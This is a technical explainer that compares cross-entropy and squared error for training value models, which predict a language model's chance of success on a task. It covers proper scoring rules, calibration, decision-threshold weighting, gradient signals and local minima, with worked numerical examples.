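# Cross-entropy or squared error for training value models that predict the probability of task success

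## What does a value model predict when a task can only succeed or fail?

A value model is a neural network that estimates how well an unfinished piece of work will turn out. For large language models, the work is usually a written answer, such as a program or the solution to a maths problem. The language model writes the answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Once the answer is complete, a program or model called a verifier checks it and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The value model makes its estimate earlier, while the answer is still being written.

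Engineers train value models on past answers whose outcomes they know. They use a loss, a formula that scores each prediction against what happened. The two common losses are cross-entropy, which comes from the probability theory of coin tosses, and squared error, which comes from fitting noisy measurements. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) trains its value model with squared error, while *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-entropy for a similar purpose.

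That job is easy to state exactly. Let a prefix s be the task prompt plus the tokens written so far, and let π be the language model that will write the rest (the literature calls it the policy). A rollout is one complete answer sampled from π. Then the value of the prefix is

V(s; π) = probability that the finished answer succeeds, if π continues from s.

Reinforcement learning defines value more broadly, as the expected sum of all future rewards, often with later rewards discounted. Yu and colleagues explain why this value is a probability when a task can only succeed or fail. There is no discount, every reward before the end is 0, and the last reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure. The sum is therefore 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of success. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) also equates value with the probability of success,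 for an agent that acts in a text environment, where the prefix holds the goal and the agent's recent observations and actions.

A value model predicts the probability that the task will end in success, not whether the work so far is correct. These can differ because, as Davidov and colleagues point out, the model doing the task can reach a correct intermediate answer and then revise it wrongly, or recover from a wrong one.

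### A tree with two branches

Suppose that a prompt allows two first steps, A and B, and that the model takes each half the time. From A it goes on to succeed 70% of the time, from B only 10%. So A has value 0.7, B has value 0.1, and the prompt has value

½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.4.

The same rule holds at every point in an answer. The value before a step is the average of the possible values after it, weighted by the probability that the model takes each step. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) relies on this rule for steps as long as 10,000 tokens. The rule implies that the value doesn't rise or fall on average as the model writes. For example, a value of 0.4 might be equally likely to rise to 0.7 or fall to 0.1, which still averages 0.4. If a value model's predictions rise on average over the course of an answer, some of them must be wrong.

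The prompt's value depends on how often the model takes each step. If further training leads the model to take step A nine times in ten, the prompt's value rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, even though the probability of success after each step is unchanged.

### The same prefix has a different value for a different model

The values at A and B usually change as well, since a stronger model can finish from places where a weaker one gets stuck. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured how often six small open models solved the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in a single attempt. The success rates ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. Each rate is one model's average value over the same 500 prompts, so differences in the prompts can't explain the gap.

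The value of a step depends on which model continues from it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Rewarding Progress* with a correct step and an incorrect one. A weak model rarely succeeds from either step and a strong model succeeds from both, so for each of these models the two steps have similar values. A third model succeeds only from the correct step, so its values for the two steps differ sharply. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) accordingly includes the continuing model in its definition of the best score for a prefix.

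A value model trained on one model's rollouts and applied to another's can thus be wrong without any fault in its training. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly. Write q for the prediction, π₁ for the model whose rollouts supplied the labels and π₂ for the model that now continues:

q − V(s; π₂) = [q − V(s; π₁)] + [V(s; π₁) − V(s; π₂)].

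More data or better training can shrink the bracket that contains q. The other bracket is the change in the true success probability when a different model takes over, and no choice of loss can remove it. If a value model outputs exactly 0.7 at A, and a weaker model that succeeds from A only 30% of the time takes over, the prediction is 0.4 too high. Qiao and colleagues found similar overestimates when a weak two-billion-parameter model continued each prefix 16 times. The predictions exceeded the observed success rates on average, and by more on problems unlike the training data. A fair comparison of losses therefore has to keep the continuing model fixed.

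In reinforcement learning, the model attempting the tasks changes with every update, so engineers normally keep retraining the value model to match. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this retraining by giving the value model a list of questions the current model has attempted, with the 0 or 1 it earned on each. The value model uses this record to predict the value of new prompts, but it does not predict values for the response prefixes that follow.

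### One outcome labels every prefix

Each rollout ends in success or failure, recorded as 1 or 0, and every prefix of the rollout usually receives that outcome as its label. Suppose the probability of success after step A is 70%, but a particular rollout takes step A and fails. The prompt, the prefix ending at A, and every longer prefix are all labeled 0. The 0 at A is a valid sample of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7.

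If 20 rollouts from the tree match the probabilities exactly, ten pass through A, of which seven succeed, and ten pass through B, of which one succeeds. The labels at A are then seven 1s and three 0s, and the labels at B are one 1 and nine 0s. All 20 rollouts share the prompt, so its labels are eight 1s and twelve 0s. The average labels are 0.7 at A, 0.1 at B and 0.4 at the prompt, which are their values.

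In real data, a long prefix normally occurs only once, with a single label of 0 or 1, so there are no repeated outcomes to average. A network can arrive at an estimate such as 0.7 only by making similar predictions for many similar prefixes, some of which led to success. All prefixes within a rollout also share the same label, so a 500-token answer yields hundreds of training examples but only one independent outcome.

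With more compute, an engineer can get better labels by sampling N rollouts from one prefix, counting the K successes, and training on the rate K/N, a soft target. Qiao and colleagues describe this as the typical practice for process reward models, which is what much of the literature calls models that score each step of a solution. The label can also come partly from the value model's own predictions further along the answer. Wen and colleagues do this once the predictions on a problem have become accurate enough. Such a bootstrapped target avoids the need to finish every rollout, but it carries over any error in the predictions.

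### Output layers

Inside a language model, each prefix produces a hidden state h, a long list of numbers. A small output layer, the value head, turns h into an estimate q. The simplest is the linear head,

q = w·h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Its output can be any number, including impossible probabilities such as 1.2 or −0.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this head, together with squared error, as the standard equipment for reinforcement learning.

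A bounded head keeps the output within the range of the reward. Typically it computes an unbounded number z, the logit, and passes it through a sigmoid:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a logit of about 0.85 to 0.7, and a logit of about −2.2 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues obtain their success probabilities this way.

Squared error works with either a linear or a sigmoid head, whereas cross-entropy needs q to be strictly between 0 and 1 because it takes the logarithms of q and 1 − q. Comparing squared error on a linear head with cross-entropy on a sigmoid head therefore changes both the loss and the head, and any difference in results could come from the sigmoid's bound on q alone. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses a third kind of head, which divides the range of values into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. The average of the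 bin values, weighted by these probabilities, is q. The training method, HL-Gauss, spreads each numerical target over neighbouring bins with a bell curve and applies cross-entropy across all the bins. This is a different loss from the cross-entropy for a single success probability.

### Where the two losses come from

Each loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that a statistical model assigns to the observed data. A lower loss means the data are more likely under the prediction.

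For cross-entropy the statistical model is a biased coin, the Bernoulli distribution. If the predicted chance of success is q, the outcome y has probability q when y = 1 and 1 − q when y = 0. One expression covers both cases:

P(y | q) = q^y × (1 − q)^(1−y).

Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss,

−y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

The probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so their losses add. If K of N rollouts from one prefix succeed, the total loss is −K ln q − (N − K) ln(1 − q). Replacing y with the soft target K/N gives this total divided by N, so the same formula works for single outcomes and success rates.

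Squared error follows from a different story about the data: the outcome equals q plus Gaussian noise, the bell-curve error of a measuring instrument, with a fixed variance σ². The negative logarithm of that density is

(q − y)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

Because σ² is fixed, the last term is constant and 1/(2σ²) only rescales (q − y)². Minimising the whole expression is therefore the same as minimising (q − y)², whose average over outcomes is the mean squared error.

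The Gaussian assumption is false for successes and failures. Every outcome is either 0 or 1, and the variance is p(1 − p), which changes with the success probability p. It is 0.21 at A and 0.09 at B. The false assumption does less harm than one might expect, because both losses are lowest on average when q equals the true probability. But they penalize wrong predictions differently. If the model predicts 0.7 and the answer fails, squared error is 0.49 and cross-entropy is about 1.20. If it predicts 0.99 and the answer fails, squared error is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1 for predictions between 0 and 1, while cross-entropy is about 4.6 and has no maximum.

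### Measuring the predictions

A value model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the prefixes it gives 0.7 succeed. Park and colleagues use two standard measures, the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes. It has the same formula as the squared-error loss but is used to evaluate a trained model, whichever loss trained it. The ECE groups predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

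Consider ten prefixes, each with one outcome. A value model gives 0.8 to five of them, of which three succeed, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one succeeds. In the 0.8 group the squared differences are 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, 1.40 in all. In the 0.2 group they come to 0.80. The Brier score is 2.20 / 10 = 0.22. For the ECE, the gap is 0.2 in the 0.8 group and zero in the 0.2 group; each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.10. Two other sets of predictions for the same ten outcomes make a useful comparison:

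| Predictions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for five, 0.2 for five | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 for five, 0.2 for five | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 for all ten | 0.24 | 0 |

Lowering 0.8 to 0.6 removes the calibration error, but the Brier score is still 0.20 because single outcomes remain uncertain even when the probabilities are right. The constant prediction of 0.4 also has an ECE of zero, although it is the same for promising and hopeless prefixes. Park and colleagues warn of both effects. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a value model is good. The Brier score penalises the constant prediction, but it mixes calibration with the ability to separate good prefixes from bad. Its size also depends on whether predictions are compared with single outcomes or, as in Park and colleagues' experiments, with success rates over many continuations.

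### What the estimate is for

How much calibration matters depends on the use, and the three main uses are ranking continuations, computing advantages and deciding when to stop. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 for A and B would serve as well as 0.7 and 0.1. This use goes back at least to 2021, when OpenAI generated 100 solutions to a maths problem and kept the one that a trained verifier ranked highest; guided decoding applies the same selection to unfinished answers. In reinforcement learning, a value model trained alongside the policy, called a critic, is used to compute the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. A step to A earns 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, and a whole rollout that succeeds earns 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, so errors in the critic's predictions carry over into the training signal. For stopping, Davidov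 and colleagues halt an answer when its estimated value falls below the value of giving up, for instance by passing the question to a person. If giving up is worth 0.2, the rule halts at B and continues at A, provided that the estimates are on the right scale. An engineer who only wants to halt a fixed share of answers needs only their order. Calibration matters more when choosing how many continuations to sample. By a formula of Park and colleagues, a 99% chance of at least one success takes 4 continuations from A and 44 from B. A value model that predicted 0.2 for B instead of 0.1 would call for only 21, which cuts the real chance to about 89%.

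## Do cross-entropy and squared error have the same correct answer?

Cross-entropy and squared error have the same correct answer, the true probability of success. They penalize errors differently, but this matters only if the value model cannot predict that probability correctly for every prefix.

### Why both losses are lowest at the true probability

Take a prefix with true value p, and suppose that the value model predicts q. The answer succeeds with probability p, for a squared error of (1 − q)², and fails with probability 1 − p, for a squared error of q². The average loss is

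p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single outcome and doesn't depend on the prediction. The rest, (q − p)², is the excess loss, the part that a better prediction would avoid. It is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else.

For cross-entropy the average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q)),

which is negative below p and positive above it, so the lowest point is again q = p. Subtracting the loss at that point leaves the excess

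p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, one with success probability p and one with q. It is never negative and is zero only when p = q. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) use these properties of the same formula to prove the result in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*.

The excess cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence, is always at least 2(q − p)², twice the excess squared error. Both excesses are zero at q = p, and because q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, the cross-entropy slope is at least 4|q − p| in size, while the slope of (q − p)² is 2|q − p| in size. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, for example, the excess squared error is 0.04 and the excess cross-entropy is about 0.082, just above the bound of 0.08. A low excess cross-entropy therefore guarantees a low excess squared error, as *The Central Role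 of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) points out. The converse does not hold, because if a prefix has a true value of 0.01 and the model predicts 0, the excess squared error is only 0.0001 but the excess cross-entropy is infinite.

Some natural-looking losses do not have their minimum at the true probability. The absolute error |q − y| averages p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which for p = 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4q. The best prediction is then 1, not 0.7, and for any p below one half it is 0. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that among all powers of |q − y|, only the square has its minimum at the true probability.

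Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if only the true probability minimizes its expected value. The term comes from scoring human forecasters. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters who want the best average score have to report what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the name to 1968 and the idea to at least 1952.

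Davidov and colleagues prove both results for language-model prefixes. Their squared-error proof also covers rewards that aren't probabilities. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. This penalty can make the total reward negative, and binary cross-entropy doesn't make sense for negative rewards.

The squared-error algebra holds for any real q, so a linear head and a bounded head have the same ideal prediction. Classification over bins can bias the prediction. Suppose that 100 equal bins cover the range from 0 to 1 and each bin's value is its midpoint. Failures fall in the lowest bin, with value 0.005, and successes in the highest, with value 0.995. A perfectly trained model gives these bins probabilities 1 − p and p, so its prediction is 0.005 + 0.99p. For a true value of 0.7 it predicts 0.698, a negligible error, but for a true value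 of 0.01 it predicts 0.0149, which is 49% too high. Ayoub and colleagues describe this kind of bias as irreducible for plain bins and propose a reparameterised loss that avoids it. The smoothing in HL-Gauss can add to the bias if the bins stop at 0 and 1, because half of each bell curve is cut off. The bias disappears if the smoothed target for a failure averages exactly 0 and the one for a success averages exactly 1.

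### What the result needs

The proof covers the average over all possible rollouts, but a training set contains only some of them. Suppose K of N rollouts from one prefix succeed, and the model can set its prediction for that prefix independently of its other predictions. The same algebra, with K/N in place of p, shows that both losses are minimised at K/N. A model with a separate parameter for every prefix would therefore make identical predictions under either loss, even on a small dataset. With one rollout per prefix, though, such a model would only memorise the outcomes, so the network needs enough data to average over similar prefixes instead.

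The network must also be able to represent the true values, an assumption called realizability. This can fail when information is missing, because the value head has to give the same prediction to any two prefixes that produce the same hidden state. If two such prefixes are equally common and have values of 0.01 and 0.5, both losses are lowest at the average, 0.255. In general, either loss leads to the average success rate among the prefixes that the head can't tell apart, so missing information alone doesn't make the two losses favor different predictions. They favor different predictions when the head can tell the prefixes apart but can't adjust its predictions independently, as when a formula with few parameters has to cover many prefixes.

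The continuations have to come from the language model whose success the engineer wants to predict, with the same sampling settings. The prefixes can come from elsewhere, because how often each one appears only changes its weight in the average loss. That doesn't change which predictions minimize the loss if the network can fit all the prefixes.

Finally, training has to find the minimum. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, warns that a strictly proper loss need not be convex (bowl-shaped) in the logit, so an optimiser can stop before finding the best fit. Squared error through a sigmoid has this problem, but cross-entropy avoids it, at least when the logit is a weighted sum of fixed inputs. Even cross-entropy doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities in practice. The small networks that Davidov and colleagues trained with it were still somewhat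 miscalibrated.

### When the model cannot fit everything

For small errors, the excess cross-entropy is about

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5 this is 2(q − p)², but at p = 0.01 it is about 50(q − p)². The same small error costs 25 times as much near the edge as in the middle. Under squared error it costs the same everywhere. The exact figures for a prediction that is 0.04 too high are:

| True value | Prediction | Excess squared error | Excess cross-entropy |
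|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.0016 | 0.0073 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.0247 |

In the last row, the approximation would give 0.081, more than three times the exact value, because an error of 0.04 isn't small compared with a true value of 0.01. The approximation still gets the direction right.

Now suppose that a model has to choose. Two equally common prefixes have true values of 0.01 and 0.5, and the model can reach only two settings. Candidate 1 predicts 0.05 and 0.5, and candidate 2 predicts 0.01 and 0.56. Each is wrong about one prefix, with these excess losses there:

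| | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (0.05 instead of 0.01) | 0.0016 | 0.0247 |
| Candidate 2 (0.56 instead of 0.50) | 0.0036 | 0.0073 |

Training with squared error would select candidate 1, and training with cross-entropy would select candidate 2. More data wouldn't make them select the same candidate, because noise in the outcomes doesn't cause the disagreement.

Sharma found the same split in a small simulation. The model had two inputs and a sigmoid output with either loss, so only the loss differed. Sharma trained it on 1,500 outcomes whose true probabilities were known, and repeated this 20 times. The true probabilities had the same form as the model in one setting and included curved terms that it couldn't represent in the other.

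| | Trained with cross-entropy | Trained with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model can fit: mean squared distance from the truth | 0.00035 | 0.00041 |
| Model can fit: cross-entropy on new outcomes | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Model cannot fit: mean squared distance from the truth | 0.0264 | 0.0253 |
| Model cannot fit: cross-entropy on new outcomes | 0.493 | 0.500 |

When the model could fit the true probabilities, the two losses gave results that differed by less than the standard errors. Each loss did better on its own measure when the model couldn't fit them. But the misfit raised the mean squared distance more than sixtyfold, while changing the loss moved it by about 4%, so in a case like this, improving the model would help far more than choosing a better loss. The simulation involved no neural networks, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language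 model.

### Losses as weights on decision thresholds

In the theory of proper losses, the reason to penalize an error more at probabilities near 0 than in the middle of the range comes from the decisions that someone might base on the prediction.

In the stopping rule, where giving up is worth t, the right choice is to finish when the true value p is above t, but someone who relies on the value model finishes when the prediction q is above t. The two choices differ only if t lies between p and q, and the wrong choice then lowers the average return by |t − p|. For example, if p is 0.1, q is 0.3 and giving up is worth 0.2, the person finishes for an average return of 0.1 and so loses 0.1. If giving up is worth 0.5, the same prediction does no harm because the person correctly gives up.

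The value of giving up may vary between users, or nobody may know it yet. So let w(t) be the weight placed on each threshold t, and add up the costs of all the wrong choices:

excess loss = ∫ |t − p| w(t) dt, taken over the thresholds between p and q.

This equals (q − p)² when w(t) = 2 everywhere, and the KL divergence when w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). Squared error therefore weights every threshold equally, while cross-entropy gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and 0.9, and about 101 at 0.01 and 0.99.

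The same weights give the loss for a single outcome. The loss for a failure is ∫ t w(t) dt over the thresholds from 0 to q, because at each of them the person carried on and gave up a return of t. The loss for a success is ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt over the thresholds from q to 1, where the person abandoned an answer that would have been right. Setting w(t) = 2 gives squared error, with a loss of q² for a failure and (1 − q)² for a success. Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives cross-entropy, with losses of −ln(1 − q) and −ln q.

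In the two-candidate example, candidate 1 causes wrong choices at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05, and candidate 2 at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.56. The second range is wider, so candidate 2 is worse when all thresholds count equally. Under cross-entropy, candidate 1 is worse, because the weight falls from about 101 to 21 across the first range but is only roughly 4 in the second.

Buja and colleagues credit this account to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Savage (1971) and, in its most general form, Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). It covers essentially every proper loss, including accuracy, the share of outcomes on the predicted side of one half. Reid and Williamson's *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) obtains accuracy by putting all the weight on a threshold of ½. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 then score the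 same, so a model can't learn probabilities from accuracy.

Savage described the same losses with a curve. Let H(p) be the lowest achievable average loss when the true value is p, which is p(1 − p) for squared error and the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for cross-entropy. For a fixed prediction q, the average loss plotted against p is the line tangent to this curve at q, and the excess loss is the gap between the line and the curve. The gap grows faster where the curve bends more sharply. The amount of bend at t is the weight w(t), which is always 2 for squared error and 1/(t(1 − t)) for cross-entropy.

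Gneiting and Raftery recall another of Savage's results, that if swapping p and q never changes the excess loss, the excess loss must be a multiple of (q − p)². Squared error is therefore the only symmetric choice, apart from its scale. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, and near 0 it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Predicting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05 adds 0.0413 to the expected loss, while predicting 0.05 when the true probability is 0.01 adds 0.0247.

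### Which weighting suits which use

The account in terms of thresholds fits the stopping problem most directly. If the value of giving up could be anything between 0 and 1, all equally likely, then the excess squared error is exactly twice the average cost of the wrong choices. When an engineer knows the value of giving up, neither standard loss is ideal, because both spend weight on thresholds that will never arise. Buja and colleagues suggest weights of the form

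w(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1), with α/(α + β) equal to the threshold.

For a threshold of 0.2, one choice is α = 2 and β = 8. Larger numbers in the same ratio concentrate the weight more tightly around the threshold. The researchers expect the benefit to be greatest for rigid models, such as linear ones, and small for models flexible enough to fit the probabilities without it. By that reasoning, the weighting would help a small head on a frozen language model more than a network in which every layer is trained.

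Sharma cautions that the weight should stay above some minimum everywhere, so that the loss still rewards correct probabilities away from the threshold. Sharma also cautions that multiplying the squared error by w(q) does not produce the intended loss. The average of that product is w(q) × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)], so the model can lower the loss by moving its prediction to where w is small, even if the old prediction was right.

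Deciding how many answers to sample requires accurate predictions near 0. For a 99% chance of at least one success, a prefix with a value of 0.01 needs 459 continuations. Candidate 1 predicts 0.05 for that prefix, so it would lead to only 90 continuations and about a 60% chance of a success. Candidate 2 would lead to 6 continuations at the other prefix instead of 7, which still gives a 98% chance. Candidate 2, which cross-entropy chooses, is therefore clearly better for this purpose. Cross-entropy puts equally heavy weight on errors near 1, but this helps little here because values of 0.95 and 0.99 require two continuations and one, respectively.

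Squared error is the better match, however, when the critic is used to compute advantages. An error of 0.04 in the critic's prediction shifts the advantage by 0.04, whether the true value is 0.01 or 0.5. An engineer who wants the smallest average squared error in the advantages should therefore weight all thresholds equally, as squared error does, and would choose candidate 1. Either loss could still train the better critic, because a network may learn faster or more reliably from one than from the other.

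Ranking needs only the right order. Davidov and colleagues squared their value model's predictions or took their square roots, which preserves their order. When they halted the same share of answers as before, the accuracy of the rest didn't change. Neither loss measures order directly, so the better loss for ranking is the one that makes predictions more precise where the competing values lie. This favours cross-entropy on a hard problem, where the continuations might have values of 0.01 and 0.05. The advantage can disappear when the values are 0.45 and 0.55, because a limited model trained with cross-entropy may be less precise in the middle so that its errors near 0 and 1 are smaller. Wang and colleagues prove better guarantees for cross-entropy when the best available choice almost never fails, but those guarantees concern how many samples it takes to choose well, not which prediction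 is correct.

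## How does each loss change what the network learns from one outcome?

Cross-entropy and squared error lead to the same prediction in the end, but a network reaches it through many small corrections, and the size of each depends on both the loss and the output layer. The training program makes these corrections by gradient descent: for each outcome (in practice, each batch), it computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales these steps.

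By the chain rule, the slope for any weight is how fast the loss changes with the number that the value head computes, multiplied by how fast that number changes with the weight. The loss and the output function affect only the first factor, called the error signal here. Training raises the prediction when the error signal is negative and lowers it when the signal is positive.

### Three error signals

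With cross-entropy and a sigmoid, the head computes the logit z. The slope of the loss with respect to q is (q − y) / (q(1 − q)), and the slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q). The two denominators cancel, which leaves

q − y.

With squared error and a sigmoid, the slope with respect to q is 2(q − y) and nothing cancels:

2(q − y) × q(1 − q).

A linear head has no sigmoid. If v is its output, the error signal is

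2(v − y).

Suppose that an answer succeeds. The error signals depend on what the model predicted beforehand:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy, sigmoid | Squared error, sigmoid | Squared error, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.16 | −1.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.02 | −1.98 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 | −1.998 |

The trend within each column matters here. The last column is on a different scale because a linear head outputs the prediction itself instead of a logit. With cross-entropy, and with squared error on a linear head, a worse mistake gives a stronger signal. Squared error through a sigmoid gives its strongest signal, about −0.30, at a prediction of one third. Below that, the signal weakens as the mistake gets worse, because a small change in the logit barely changes q where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

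The choice of loss can greatly affect how quickly the network corrects a wrong prediction. If every attempt from a prefix now succeeds, the logit can move freely, and the learning rate is 0.1, cross-entropy needs about 56 updates to raise a prediction from 0.01 to 0.5. Squared error through the same sigmoid needs about 580. Starting from 0.001, cross-entropy needs about 79 updates and squared error about 5,100. A linear head trained with squared error reaches 0.5 in three or four updates from either starting point.

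*Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) also derives the loss from the error signal. If the error signal at a sigmoid's logit must equal q − y, then the slope of the loss with respect to q must be (q − y) / (q(1 − q)). Integrating that slope gives cross-entropy, up to a constant.

Squared error through a sigmoid gives the same training signal as cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight of 2q(1 − q). The weight is 0.5 at a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.02 at 0.01, the same 25-fold ratio as in the excess losses. It depends only on the prediction, so it doesn't favor successes or failures. If a prediction of 0.01 is right, 100 attempts bring on average one success with a cross-entropy signal of −0.99 and 99 failures with signals of 0.01. These signals add up to zero, both before and after they are multiplied by 0.02.

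Squared error through a sigmoid gives outcomes little weight when the prediction is near 0 or 1, which matters when that prediction is wrong. Suppose reinforcement learning has raised the true value of a prefix from 0.01 to 0.3, but the value model still predicts 0.01. The average error signal is −0.29 with cross-entropy but only −0.006 with squared error. An adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, can make up for signals that are small everywhere. It can't change the relative weights that squared error gives to prefixes within a batch, so a prefix predicted at 0.5 still counts 25 times as much as one predicted at 0.01.

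In all three designs, the gradient that reaches the hidden state h is the error signal times the head's weights w. The loss therefore changes the gradient's size and sign, but the gradient always lies along w. *Start Classifying* contrasts this limit with many-bin heads.

### Predictions below 0 and above 1

The linear head learns quickly from confident mistakes, but its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, suppose four prefixes differ only in a feature x, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The model always fails from the prefixes at 0 and 1, and always succeeds from those at 2 and 3. Even the line with the lowest squared error, v = 0.4x − 0.1, predicts −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, and the first and last of these are not valid probabilities. At x = 3, every success gives an error signal of +0.2, which pushes the prediction down.

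A large step can also push a linear head's prediction outside the range 0 to 1. Suppose h consists of 4,000 numbers of typical size 1, so its squared length is about 4,000, and the learning rate is 0.0005. If the head predicts 0.5 and the answer succeeds, one plain gradient step on w with squared error raises the prediction to 2.5. With cross-entropy, a step at the same learning rate raises the logit from 0 to 1 and the prediction from 0.5 to 0.73.

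If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their average must too. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives its critic a bounded head for this reason, and the bounded head also made training more stable. A simpler option is to clip the output of an unbounded head, replacing −0.1 with 0 and 1.1 with 1. Clipping a finished model's output never makes a prediction less accurate, since the true value is always within the range. Clipping during training is riskier because the clipped output has zero slope outside the range, so a failure that the head predicted at 1.1 produces no correction.

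Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, tried several heads for rewards of −1 and 1, all with squared error. A linear head with clipping was unstable, and so was a tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A sigmoid stretched to the same range worked better. But tanh(z) equals 2σ(2z) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, so a tanh is just the stretched sigmoid with its logit doubled. The shape of the curve therefore can't explain the tanh's instability. Larger effective steps might, and a lower learning rate or smaller starting weights might have prevented it.

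Using rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 makes the error signal four times as large, so a success with a predicted probability of 1% gives about −0.08 instead of −0.02. Learning is still slow, because the signal still shrinks toward zero as the mistake gets worse.

### Matching the loss to the output function

The cancellation that gives cross-entropy its simple error signal is a special case of a general rule. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, start from any smooth, increasing output function φ and construct a loss for it:

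The loss is L(y, q) = ∫ (φ(z) − y) dz, with z running from the value where φ(z) = y to the value where φ(z) = q.

The matching loss for an output function φ is the loss whose slope with respect to φ's input z is φ(z) − y, the prediction minus the label. It is cross-entropy if φ is a sigmoid, and squared error (apart from a factor of ½) if φ leaves its input unchanged, as a linear head does. Of the three designs, only squared error through a sigmoid uses a loss that doesn't match its output function.

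A matching loss is convex in z, because its second derivative is the slope of φ, which is never negative. For cross-entropy this is q(1 − q). *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) makes the same comparison of second derivatives to argue against squared error in logistic regression, the simplest model with a sigmoid output. After a success, the second derivative of squared error through a sigmoid is

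2q(1 − q)²(3q − 1),

which is negative for any prediction below one third. After a failure, it is negative for any prediction above two thirds. The loss curves the wrong way exactly where the model is confidently mistaken.

Whether cross-entropy is convex depends on the output function it is paired with. *Selective Matching Losses* (2025) points out that cross-entropy can stop being convex when that function is more complicated than a plain sigmoid.

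Without convexity, gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. Auer and colleagues show this with a single weight w and two training examples, one with input 10 and target 0.55, the other with input 0.7 and target 0.25. The total squared error through a sigmoid is lowest near w = 0.01, at about 0.064, but has another minimum near w = −1.6, at about 0.30. Training that starts from w = −1 ends at the worse one. Cross-entropy on the same examples has only one minimum.

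The number of local minima can grow quickly. For a sigmoid unit with d inputs and n training examples, Auer and colleagues construct data with ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs can give 25. The proof relies on the flat parts of the sigmoid. Far from its own minimum, each example adds an almost constant amount to the total error, so it doesn't remove the minima created by other examples. When inputs affect separate weights, the counts multiply because any minimum along one weight can combine with any minimum along another.

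These examples need targets strictly between 0 and 1, which repeated successes and failures from the same prefix can supply. If 11 of 20 attempts from one prefix succeed, the total squared error of a prediction q is 20(q − 0.55)² plus a constant. Twenty such outcomes at each of two prefixes therefore reproduce the two-example case exactly.

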